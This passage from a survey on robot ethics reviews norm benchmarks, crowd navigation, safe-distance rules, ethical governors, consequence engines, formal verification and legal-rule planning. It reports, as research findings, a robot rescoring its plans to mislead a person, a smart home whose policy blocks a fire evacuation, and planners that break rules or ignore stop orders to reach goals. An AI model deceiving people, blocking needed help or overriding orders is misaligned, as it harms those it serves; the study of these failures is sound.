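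The same robot is then about to carry a knife to someone whose back is turned. It compares its plan with three remembered scenes and gives each a similarity score:

- Someone creeps up on a person and hits them with a baseball bat (0.4465).
- Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers (0.4285).
- Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them (0.2910).

The closest match is an assault, so the robot changes its plan. Once it adds a spoken warning, the saucepan scene becomes the closest match and the robot goes ahead. This is the right result, but if the flowers scene had scored just 0.02 higher, the robot would have walked up silently with the knife, because surprising someone with flowers is fine. The example illustrates a proposed design, and three scenes are far too few to show how often it would work.

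Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, attach norms to roles instead. They define an institution as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms, and use football as the example. The rule that a goalkeeper may handle the ball in the penalty area applies to whoever is in goal. Children playing in a meadow can use two trees as the goalposts. An agent joins or leaves an institution when its role assignment changes, and a role's norms apply to the agent only while it holds that role. A robot collecting medicine from a pharmacy hatch would take the role of last in the queue, which carries a duty to wait, and would lose that duty when it left with the medicine.

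This works as long as the robot can recognize a queue, but three people standing near a hatch may be waiting for medicine or just chatting.

### Testing whether models notice the norm

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, are obvious candidates for recognising such situations. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 1,853 questions about first-person video clips. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of staying safe. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Always picking the same option would have scored 25.3 percent. Rezaei and colleagues attribute more than 70 percent of the errors to poor reasoning about norms and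 less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

*Act2See* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a verified subset of the questions. The same model scored 47.2 percent in the original paper, but some of the rise probably comes from the change of questions.

The human score may also be less reliable than it looks. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review EgoNormia's official answers, and the reviewers frequently disagreed, often because the answers neglected immediate safety. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the official answer was about clearing up afterwards. NoRA has models propose their own actions and link them to visible facts and reasons. When two annotators independently worked on the same 20 clips, their agreement was 0.81 on which actions were reasonable but only 0.61 on which one to take. Without a list of options, people may agree much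 less than 92 percent of the time.

Models are also easily influenced by what other people are doing. *EgoGapBench* (2026) added a fifth answer to questions about what to do next. When the extra answer was a random action, accuracy was 57.5 percent in one set of results and 62.6 percent in another. When it was an action visible in the video, accuracy was 42.4 and 32.4 percent. This would be a problem in a hospital, where a nurse is allowed to step behind a patient's curtain but a delivery robot is not.

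#### From answering questions to acting

A model that chooses the right answer may not act on it. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro to plan actions in 550 simulated scenes. The instructions gave a goal, such as picking up a toy from a collection point, but didn't mention the relevant norm, such as joining the back of the queue. The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 percent. When the instructions included the exact rule, compliance rose to 63.8 percent. In the queue scenes, compliance rose from 9.3 percent to only 32.0 percent when the models were told not to cut in line.

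The models did much better on "giving way", rising from 38 to 97 percent when they were told the rule, but the test is generous. In these scenes, the agent's goal is a teddy bear with someone standing near it. The agent complies if it speaks to the person before going for the bear, but speaking to them also counts as reaching the goal, so a plan to say "excuse me" and do nothing else gets full marks.

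Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms from a database, which raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 percent. A description of the relevant facts in the scene raised it to 67.1 percent. They conclude that the harder part is identifying which visible facts matter. This fits the EgoNormia finding, since a model can detect an open bedroom door without treating it as a reason to stay out. But part of the improvement may have come from hints in some of the descriptions. The one for private rooms, for example, told the model to consider whether it should go in.

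None of these action scores has a human comparison. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) also lacks one. It tested whether three small open models could sort images from a robot's camera into four levels of danger based on Hall's zones. The models did no better than chance overall. One version caught 79 percent of the most dangerous scenes but raised a great many false alarms. The test provides little evidence about larger models, and a robot with a depth sensor can measure the distance directly.

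#### Robots on a campus and newcomers in a café

The results look better for ordinary navigation. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked models and people about 60 scenes that robots had recorded on a university campus. The questions covered where people were, how they were moving, and whether they were interacting with the robot. Each score is the average share of human respondents who gave the same answer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.62 and an average person 0.60, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The maximum possible score was 0.74, for always giving the most popular human answer. Simple hand-written rules applied to people's tracked positions scored 0.64, slightly more than the best model, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

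*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which 54 people and a model chose among three or four paths drawn on each image. The model's top two choices matched the main human preferences in most scenes. This result is encouraging but easy to achieve, because two random picks would include the most popular path at least half the time.

All these tests use norms that a model could have read about. A care home also has customs that nobody has written down, such as which chair belongs to whom. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café or shop with an arbitrary hidden rule, for example which door to leave by. A red cross appears over anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without any violations. The best of the seven language models tested, which included Claude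 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 55.3 percent of the trials. The researchers also recruited 50 people but report only the best human performance on each norm. That is enough to check that the tasks can be solved, but an ordinary person might do much worse.

The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned. A robot with this weakness would have to take a resident's chair before learning that it shouldn't, and might need to repeat the mistake with several residents.

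### When caution leaves no path

Even a robot that recognises the right norm may be unable to follow it. Suppose a robot 0.6 metres wide is in a corridor 3 metres wide, and two people, each half a metre wide, are walking towards it side by side. The centre of each person is 1 metre from the nearest wall, which leaves a gap of 0.75 metres beside either wall, so the robot fits. But the robot will meet them in two seconds, and it has to allow for them to drift. If it allows 0.3 metres sideways per second, the gap it can count on shrinks to 0.15 metres. If the robot treats avoiding any possible collision as a constraint, it has no permitted path, so it stops in the middle of the corridor, in the way of both people.

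Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Better predictions would help here, but Trautman and Krause argued that they are not enough in a dense crowd. Even a robot that knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence might find no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that predicts each person's path separately doesn't account for this.

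Their remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's own:

probability of a set of paths ∝ (how likely each path is on its own) × (a factor close to zero if any two paths nearly collide)

The robot looks for the most probable set of paths for itself and the people nearby, then follows its own. In the corridor, both people might shift 30 centimetres to their right while the robot keeps close to the wall on its own right. Trautman and colleagues later tested the approach in a busy university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version.

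A robot that expects people to make room heads for a gap that hasn't opened yet. Someone who is looking at her phone, can't see the robot or is leaning on a walking frame may not move aside, so the robot still needs to be able to stop in time. Relying on people to help avoid collisions also raises the question of how much they should have to do.

### A safe following distance and a rule for fault

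Rules for keeping distance and giving way are most developed for road traffic. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which turns a driver's duty of care into formulas. The simplest gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front, assuming the worst behaviour that the rear car should reasonably prepare for.

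1. The front car, travelling at v_f, brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. It stops after v_f²/2b_max.
2. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case, it accelerates at a_max throughout that time and covers v_r·ρ + ½a_max·ρ².
3. The rear car is now travelling at v_r + a_max·ρ. It brakes at b_min, the least braking that the rule demands of it, and needs a further (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/2b_min to stop.
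4. The safe distance is everything the rear car covers minus what the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

d = v_r·ρ + ½a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the minimum and maximum braking are 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 metres before it brakes. By then it is travelling at 11 m/s and needs 121/8 ≈ 15.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 100/16 = 6.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 5.25 + 15.1 − 6.25 ≈ 14.1 metres.

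The same formula works for a robot that follows a patient down a corridor. In an invented example, both move at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds, can accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and brakes at 1 m/s², while the patient can stop at 4 m/s². The safe distance is then 0.69 metres. That is enough to avoid hitting her, but few people would want a machine following them that closely, so the robot needs the social cost as well.

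#### How the rule assigns fault

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means braking at b_min or harder after its response time. If it is following at 10 metres, fails to do this and hits the front car, it is at fault.

Suppose instead that a car swerves from the next lane into a space 8 metres ahead. The distance along the road was already below 14.1 metres, but this was harmless while the cars were in separate lanes. The sideways movement made the situation dangerous, so the duty to respond falls on the car that swerved. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone always makes the proper response, nobody causes a collision. They also include some duties that don't depend on fault, such as avoiding a crash someone else caused if this is possible without causing another.

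George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, object that human drivers may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. The objection is stronger in a hospital corridor because walking, unlike driving, doesn't require passing a test.

Choosing the parameters also involves much of the moral judgement. If a regulator raises b_min from 4 to 8 m/s², the safe distance falls from 14.1 to 6.6 metres. A driver following at 10 metres would then comply with the rule instead of breaking it, but she would have to brake twice as hard in an emergency.

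### Counting the options an agent takes away

George and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a collision. It counts how many safe moves one agent leaves another, and compares this with the number it would have left by making the move expected of it. They call the expected move the *move de rigueur*. For agents i and j,

FeAR = (n_expected − n_actual) / n_expected

where n_expected is the number of safe moves j would have had if i had made its expected move, and n_actual is the number j really has. FeAR stands for feasible action-space reduction, and the full definition also keeps the result between −1 and 1. A positive score means that i was assertive towards j, and a negative score means that it was courteous. A score of 1 means that i left j with no safe move at all.

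The measure resembles empowerment, which also depends on how many options a person has, but it compares that number with how many the person would have if the robot followed the norm. In the earlier corridor example, a patient has three squares available, or two if the robot stands next to her. If the robot is expected to back away but stays, its score is (3 − 2)/3 ≈ 0.33. If it is expected to stay and does, its score is 0, although she still has only two squares available.

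One of George and colleagues' cases shows how much depends on the expected move. Agent 1 is to the left of agent 2 in a narrow lane, and both move one square to the right, which leaves each with five safe moves.

| What both agents are expected to do | Agent 1's score towards agent 2 | Agent 2's score towards agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0.17 (assertive) | −0.25 (courteous) |
| Move one square right | 0 | 0 |
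| Move two squares right | −0.25 (courteous) | 0.17 (assertive) |

Nothing about the movements differs between the rows, yet the agents swap roles.

An agent's score can also change because of what a third party does. In a simulated intersection, one car is caught between a car behind it and another crossing ahead. The rear car's score towards the trapped car drops from 0.7 to 0.4 when the crossing car decides to wait, although the rear car does the same thing in both cases. The drop makes some sense as a measure of causal influence, since the trapped car now has other ways out, but it would be an odd basis for blame because the rear driver was no more careful.

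The measure is calculated from a single instant, so it doesn't account for who arrived first or who has been waiting. It assumes all moves are equally likely, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of agents, which George and colleagues say makes it impractical in real time.

### Learning how people share the work

A designer can estimate from recordings how people divide the work of avoiding each other, instead of stating the expected moves. Ryan Cosner, Yuxiao Chen, Karen Leung and Marco Pavone (2023) did this for driving. They use a control barrier function to set how much two vehicles must do together to stay safe, then learn from real driving data what share each vehicle takes in a given situation.

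The same idea applies when a robot and a nurse meet in a corridor. Suppose they would pass 0.4 metres apart but need 1 metre, so together they must move another 0.6 metres. With equal shares, each moves 0.3 metres. If the recordings show that people usually make three quarters of the adjustment when they meet a robot, the robot will move only 0.15 metres and leave 0.45 to her. This avoids the freezing that comes from assuming nobody else will make room. But if she doesn't move, they pass 0.55 metres apart.

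Learned shares describe what people do, which may not be fair. People might make way for a robot because they are afraid of it, and a robot trained on their behaviour would learn to expect them to move. If later recordings include that robot, its share could shrink further. Robots trained this way could also learn unfair human habits, such as expecting junior staff to step aside for senior ones.

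### Who ought to yield

Suppose a patient on crutches is walking down the middle of a corridor where everyone is supposed to keep right. She leaves the robot fewer safe moves than she would by keeping right, so her FeAR score towards it is positive. The robot should still get out of her way, because it can move aside easily and she might fall if she had to. An ambulance with its siren on also reduces other drivers' options, but they should still let it through.

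In both cases, who should yield depends on who is more vulnerable, whose errand is more urgent and who can move aside more easily, not on the degree of causal influence. A designer can build these reasons into the expected moves, for example by making robots yield to anyone on crutches. But then the designer has already decided who should yield, and the measure only identifies who departed from that decision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety similarly relies on traffic rules to determine who has priority at junctions, and learned shares rely on habit.

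George and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They claim to measure only causal responsibility, which they consider a prerequisite for blame. They hope the scores will help people argue about hard cases, and that seems a reasonable use.

A hospital could try to avoid the problem by making its robots yield to everyone, which is a decent default for a robot that carries laundry. But a robot that always yields might wait several minutes to cross a busy corridor at visiting time, and if it is carrying blood to an operating theatre, the delay could harm the patient.

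## Checking an action against ethical rules before it is carried out

Once a hospital has decided who gives way to whom, the robot has to apply that rule to every movement. Designers can write the rule into the motion planner, or leave the planner unchanged and add an ethical governor, a separate checker that can block an action before the robot carries it out.

### Arkin's veto

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an ethical governor for armed robots in 2009. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit them with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

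The governor checks only lethal actions. It checks them against prohibitions, which come mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders.

1. Software turns sensor data and mission details into yes-or-no statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. If any prohibition applies, the governor vetoes the attack.
3. If no order requires the attack, the governor vetoes it as well. An attack that nothing forbids still needs a positive reason.
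4. If the attack passes both tests, the governor looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the damage to civilians and buildings low. It vetoes the attack if the damage would still exceed a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues against such weapons, describes the early steps as yes-or-no questions and the last as a utilitarian evaluation. Breaking a prohibition therefore rules an action out, while civilian harm counts against it and must stay within a limit.

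Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor vetoed the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another run, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, although the attack might have killed the people in the taxi.

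Shim and Arkin reused the design in health care in 2017. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* explains, their version monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other, instead of monitoring a robot.

### The judgement a veto needs

In the funeral example, the simulation supplied the governor with the fact that the people were enemy soldiers. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Arkin had openly assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately.

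Human Rights Watch illustrates this assumption with the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand the scene, but a robot might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. If it did, a governor would apply even flawless rules to the wrong facts. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same objection about wars in which fighters wear no uniform.

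Part of this objection is weaker now, because machine vision has improved greatly since 2012 and a current model might well recognise a toy gun. But Sharkey also points out that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little to implement. Whether someone is taking part in the fighting can also depend on their intentions, which better vision may not reveal.

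Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least collateral damage, and a hard one, deciding whether the expected gain justifies an attack at all. Arkin's search addresses the easy problem. People had already answered the hard one when they rated the convoy's importance at 2 out of 5 and wrote a table, with values they called hypothetical, in which a 2 permits "low" collateral damage.

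A governor for the rehabilitation arm would have the same weakness, because it could enforce a patient's refusal only after another part of the robot had recognised a groan or a stiffened elbow as a refusal.

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* objects to the term "ethical governor". The steam engine's governor involved no conflict of interest, because an owner gains nothing from an engine that runs out of control, but a commander may badly want to take a shot that an ethical governor forbids. Arkin's design partly allows for this by requiring special two-key permission to change the stored laws of war. A clinic paid for each completed session would have a milder version of the same conflict.

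A veto also can't make a robot help anyone. Doing nothing is usually a safe fallback for a weapon, but not for a robot that sees a patient about to fall.

### Simulating each action and scoring the result

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) designed a checker that compares all the robot's options, including standing still. They call its central part a consequence engine. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is close enough to get in her way.

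1. The robot takes its own position and heading, and the person's, from a tracking system.
2. It simulates each action it could take next, together with what the person would do in response.
3. It scores the outcome for the robot and for the person separately: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person.

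| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The robot goes ahead and right. A governor that simply prohibited collisions with people would have vetoed this move and let her fall.

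The engine needs a fast simulator. Winfield and colleagues' simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to follow 30 different actions for 10 seconds each. That is fast enough for a robot to intercept someone who is walking.

#### One person in danger, then two

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres with a virtual hole in the middle. One robot had the consequence engine, and the others stood in for people. The stand-ins drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, so the robot with the engine could save one by driving into its path and making it swerve.

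On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot left its route and rescued it every time. The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, from equal distances. The robot saved exactly one in 16 of 33 runs and both in 3, so it saved at least one about 58 percent of the time. Both fell in the other 14 runs, according to Gizmodo, quoting *New Scientist*.

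The robot's limited success depended on noise. The engine had no rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, so in some runs the robot tried to reach both and reached neither. In others, one stand-in happened to start slightly earlier or closer, and the robot went to that one first. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

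They are right that engineers shouldn't decide alone whether a child should be saved before an adult. But the two stand-ins were identical, and on almost any ethical view, saving one of them is better than saving neither. Picking one at random and sticking with that choice would have been fair to both and would probably have prevented many of the 14 failures.

The successes depended on a simple setup. An overhead camera system supplied everyone's position, the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulator, and the stand-ins for people moved much as the simulator predicted. A real person might instead stop, run or push the robot aside.

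#### What the simulator leaves out

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* defends judging actions by their results on practical grounds, because a simulator can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or has virtues. Judging by results makes the consequence engine good at preventing falls but poor at respecting refusals. If the patient asks for a break during a lift, and finishing the lift and lowering the arm are both physically safe, the engine scores both as 0 for her. The robot then carries on with its task because neither option is rated ethically better.

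The designer could add "overrides her refusal" as an outcome with its own danger score. But a physical simulator would never produce that outcome, so another component would have to report it, and Sharkey's objection would apply again.

### The same design with one line changed

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed how easily someone could turn this design against the people it protects. They used two Nao humanoids, each 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other had the correct answer and could stay still, walk to either button, or point to either one. Its software assumed that the person would follow its advice.

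The software predicted where the person and the robot would end up after each action, and scored both positions with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance from the wrong button. Someone who ends up on the wrong button gets about 0.08, and someone well away from it gets close to 1. With q_h for the person's score and q_e for the robot's, a single line of code then sets the total score that the robot maximises.

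| Version | Total score | Person heads for the wrong button | Person heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Robot points to the right button | Robot does nothing |
| Competitive | q_e | Robot goes to the right button itself | Robot goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the wrong button |

The aggressive robot misleads the person but gains nothing by doing so. It makes the same predictions as the ethical robot and picks the action that the ethical robot would rank last.

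The result isn't surprising, since any program that searches for the best outcome can search for the worst one instead. It matters because predicting what will hurt someone is the hard part of building an ethical robot, and that ability works equally well for preventing harm and causing it. Limits in the robot's body are safer in this respect, since changing the scoring line can't remove them.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered having each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker and concluded that preventing misuse requires law. A programmer could also put in the minus sign by mistake.

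### What a proof about a checker covers

Formal verification can catch such a mistake because it tests a program against a precise requirement in every case the model allows. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine so that a model checker could explore it. Their simulated world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole at each step.

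The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because people sometimes did when the hole lay between them and the robot. It did prove the weaker claim that, for each person, if the robot believes she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in.

A separate calculation showed that one person never fell and the other fell about 72 percent of the time. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and from there it often couldn't reach the second person. The engine followed its priorities correctly at every step, but it evaluated only one action ahead, so it didn't count being in the wrong place for the next rescue as a harm.

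Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes (the person falls, the person collides, the robot falls, the robot collides). This makes 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 cases in total. In every case, the engine chose an action that would put the person in the hole only when all the other actions would too, whereas an engine with the minus sign would have failed this test.

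Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied verification to the choice between whole plans. *Formal Raising* (2026) explains that such a proof establishes that the machine selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy. If the planner offers only bad plans, the machine picks the least bad one, and if the policy is wrong, the machine still follows it.

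The proofs concern only what the robot believes, so they can hold even if it fails to notice that someone is in danger and lets her fall. They also assume that the simulator predicts outcomes correctly and that people have set the priorities beforehand. The 2015 engine had to treat any harm to a person as worse than any harm to the robot, so it couldn't let the robot move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction. It also judged an outcome equally bad in every context. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), verifying a complete robot is probably infeasible because the robot is so complex and some of its parts learn.

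#### The house that would not evacuate

Even people who write an ethical policy carefully can misunderstand what it implies. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a mistake from their own work on a smart home. The software followed the principle of double effect, which says, among other things, that a bad effect may not be the means to a good one.

A fire breaks out at night. The house can turn on the lights and tell people to leave, and they can get out only if they can see. The designers had given safety a value of 10 and burning lights a value of −1, for the electricity. Simple addition gives 9, so the house should obviously turn on the lights. But the lit lamps were a bad effect, and they were the means by which people would escape, so the principle forbade it. The house would not carry out the evacuation. (By the designers' own list of conditions,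 the plan also failed for another reason: the house intended the lights to be on, and nobody may intend a bad effect.)

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards listing electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Having the lights on would then no longer count as bad in itself, which would solve both problems.

Each line of the original model looks reasonable, and a householder might well have approved it. It would also have been possible to prove that the software applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend also checking specific scenarios, for example that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire, day or night. Such tests can expose a bad policy, but only in situations that someone thought to describe.

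### A language classifier as the governor

Hand-written priorities are easy to verify but cover few situations. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, tried to get wider coverage by learning the judgements from examples. Their governor, published in March 2026, uses DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained on descriptions of everyday actions labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. The model reads a description of the robot's task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

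R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U, which is meant to measure uncertainty, equals 1 minus the larger of the model's two probabilities. V is the variance of those probabilities. If R is below a threshold τ, the robot carries out the task. Otherwise, it moves its arm to a safe pose.

The model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable descriptions and 866 unsafe ones, an accuracy of about 73 percent. It raised 324 false alarms and missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases, almost a third. The researchers describe the governor as a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should make more false alarms than misses, and this one made fewer. A larger current model would very likely score better.

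#### Two terms that work against each other

A better model would not repair the formula. With only two classes, the probabilities are p and 1 − p, and their sample variance is

V = 2(p − 0.5)²

This is zero when the model is completely undecided and largest when it is certain. U does the reverse.

| p | U | V | 0.2U + 0.2V | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.084 | 0.14 |
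| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.076 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.084 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.70 |

Together, U and V add between 0.075 and 0.1 to the score whatever the model's output, so a completely undecided model gets the same addition as a completely certain one. (Some software calculates variance in a way that halves V. It would still rise with confidence, but R could then never exceed 0.65, and the researchers report scores up to about 0.67.)

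Moreover, R depends only on p and always rises with it, so every threshold on R is equivalent to a threshold on p. For example, a governor that blocks tasks when R reaches 0.3 makes the same decisions as one that blocks them when p reaches about 0.37. The extra terms can't make the robot more careful in doubtful cases, because they add no information beyond p.

Lowering τ would catch more unsafe tasks but also cause more false alarms. It might catch only a few more, because the reported scores cluster around 0.10 to 0.15 and 0.65 to 0.70, close to the lowest and highest values the formula allows. The model apparently assigned near-certain probabilities to most descriptions, although it misclassified more than a quarter of them.

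#### A verdict on a sentence

The governor never receives camera images or force readings. The sentence "Lift the patient's arm to shoulder height" therefore gets the same score even if the patient has said stop, her shoulder is dislocated, or someone else has walked into the arm's path. Such a filter could reasonably reject "hit the patient", which is wrong in almost any setting, but it can't judge whether an ordinary task has become wrong because of what is happening in the room.

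Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present the system as a complement to physical safety controls and plan to add vision and a way to sense how close people are. In the rule software of De Sanctis and colleagues, the verdict already depends on circumstances such as whether the patient has stopped exercising.

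## From a written rule to a movement: measured failures of translation

Critics of the ethical governor objected that it depends on facts that another part of the robot must supply. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much this matters. They gave a simulated robot arm a simple rule, to keep a cube out of the centre cell of a grid, and made it judge the cube's position from camera images. A planner that discarded every push it expected to break the rule still broke it in about a third of its runs.

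### A ban, an exception and a duty to repair

Waldner and colleagues wrote their rules in defeasible deontic logic. A deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and a rule is defeasible if a stronger rule can override its conclusion. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Encoding legislation* that the programmer states which rules are stronger. If two rules conflict and neither is stronger, no conclusion follows. A programmer could resolve the contradiction in the nursing home by ranking the curtain rule above the manager's rule.

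Three of the rules for the cube show how the logic works.

- Ban: the cube must not be in the centre cell.
- Exception: if a coloured sign is green, the cube may be in the centre cell. This rule is stronger than the ban.
- Repair duty: must (not be in the centre ⊗ leave the centre).

The symbol ⊗ means roughly "or, failing that". The duty to leave takes effect only when the cube is in the cell illegally.

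Repair duties are hard to express in simpler logics. If obligations describe an ideal world, the cube is never in the forbidden cell in that world, so a duty to leave the cell never applies. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about such duties in 1963, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes it as the paradox of deontic logic that has received the most attention.

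Early in each run the sign turns yellow, and the robot must take the cube to a yellow cell before going anywhere else. If the cube gets there without having passed through the centre, the sign turns green. Otherwise it turns red and the robot must stop moving.

The exception worked as intended. The planner that discards illegal pushes moved the cube into the centre on 7.4 percent of its decisions when the ban applied, and on 53.5 percent when the sign was green. To test the repair duty, Waldner and colleagues changed the law mid-run, cancelling any green sign and ordering the cube back to its starting cell. In 152 of 400 runs the cube was in the centre when the law changed, and in 112 of those it had been there legally until then. The robot moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

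### Discarding illegal pushes or charging for them

In each task, the robot must push the cube from one of the eight outer cells to the opposite one, so the direct route crosses the centre. Every agent completed 400 runs, 50 variations of each of the eight tasks. A learned "world model" predicts the result of a push from the camera image, and small programs called probes extract the cube's position from that prediction. The planner compares many sequences of up to three pushes and replans after every push.

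The researchers compared three agents that differ only in what they do with a push that the software expects to be illegal. One ignores the law. Another discards the push, which makes the law a constraint. The third treats the law as a cost: it picks the plan with the lowest total of

distance from the goal at the end + 6.7 cm × number of illegal pushes

With that penalty, a plan with one illegal push scores better than the best legal plan if it leaves the cube more than 6.7 centimetres closer to its goal.

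| What the agent does with an illegal push | Cube reached its goal | No part of the cube entered the centre illegally |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Charges for the push | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The last column covers only the rule about the centre cell. Under the full set of rules, the agent that discards illegal pushes complied in 64.7 percent of runs.

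Neither column is enough on its own to judge an agent. The agent penalized for illegal pushes reached the goal in 95.8 percent of its runs but obeyed the rule in only 44.8 percent, so in at least 51 percent it reached the goal after breaking the rule. A clinic that recorded only completed deliveries or exercises would miss these violations.

Much of the one-third difference in successes probably comes from the rule about the red sign, so it doesn't show that constraints generally reduce a robot's successes by that much. The agent that discards illegal pushes obeyed the order to stop at all 1,311 steps where it applied, and a robot that stands still can't reach its goal. The agent that penalizes illegal pushes obeyed at only 215 of 568 steps, so some of its successes came from driving on when it should have stopped. Waldner and colleagues also report results for only one penalty size. A larger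 penalty would have made this agent behave more like the one that discards illegal pushes.

### From the camera to the rule

The agent that discards illegal pushes broke the rule because it was wrong about where the cube was or where a push would take it. Waldner and colleagues call this the grounding gap. The agent never chose to break the rule when it had a legal option.

The predicted position was, on average, 3.1 centimetres from the true one. That error is small in absolute terms, but the cube is 9 centimetres wide and each cell 13.3, so a cube in the exact middle of a neighbouring cell is only about 2 centimetres from the forbidden one. One prediction in ten was off by at least 6.7 centimetres, half a cell, and one in a hundred by at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell.

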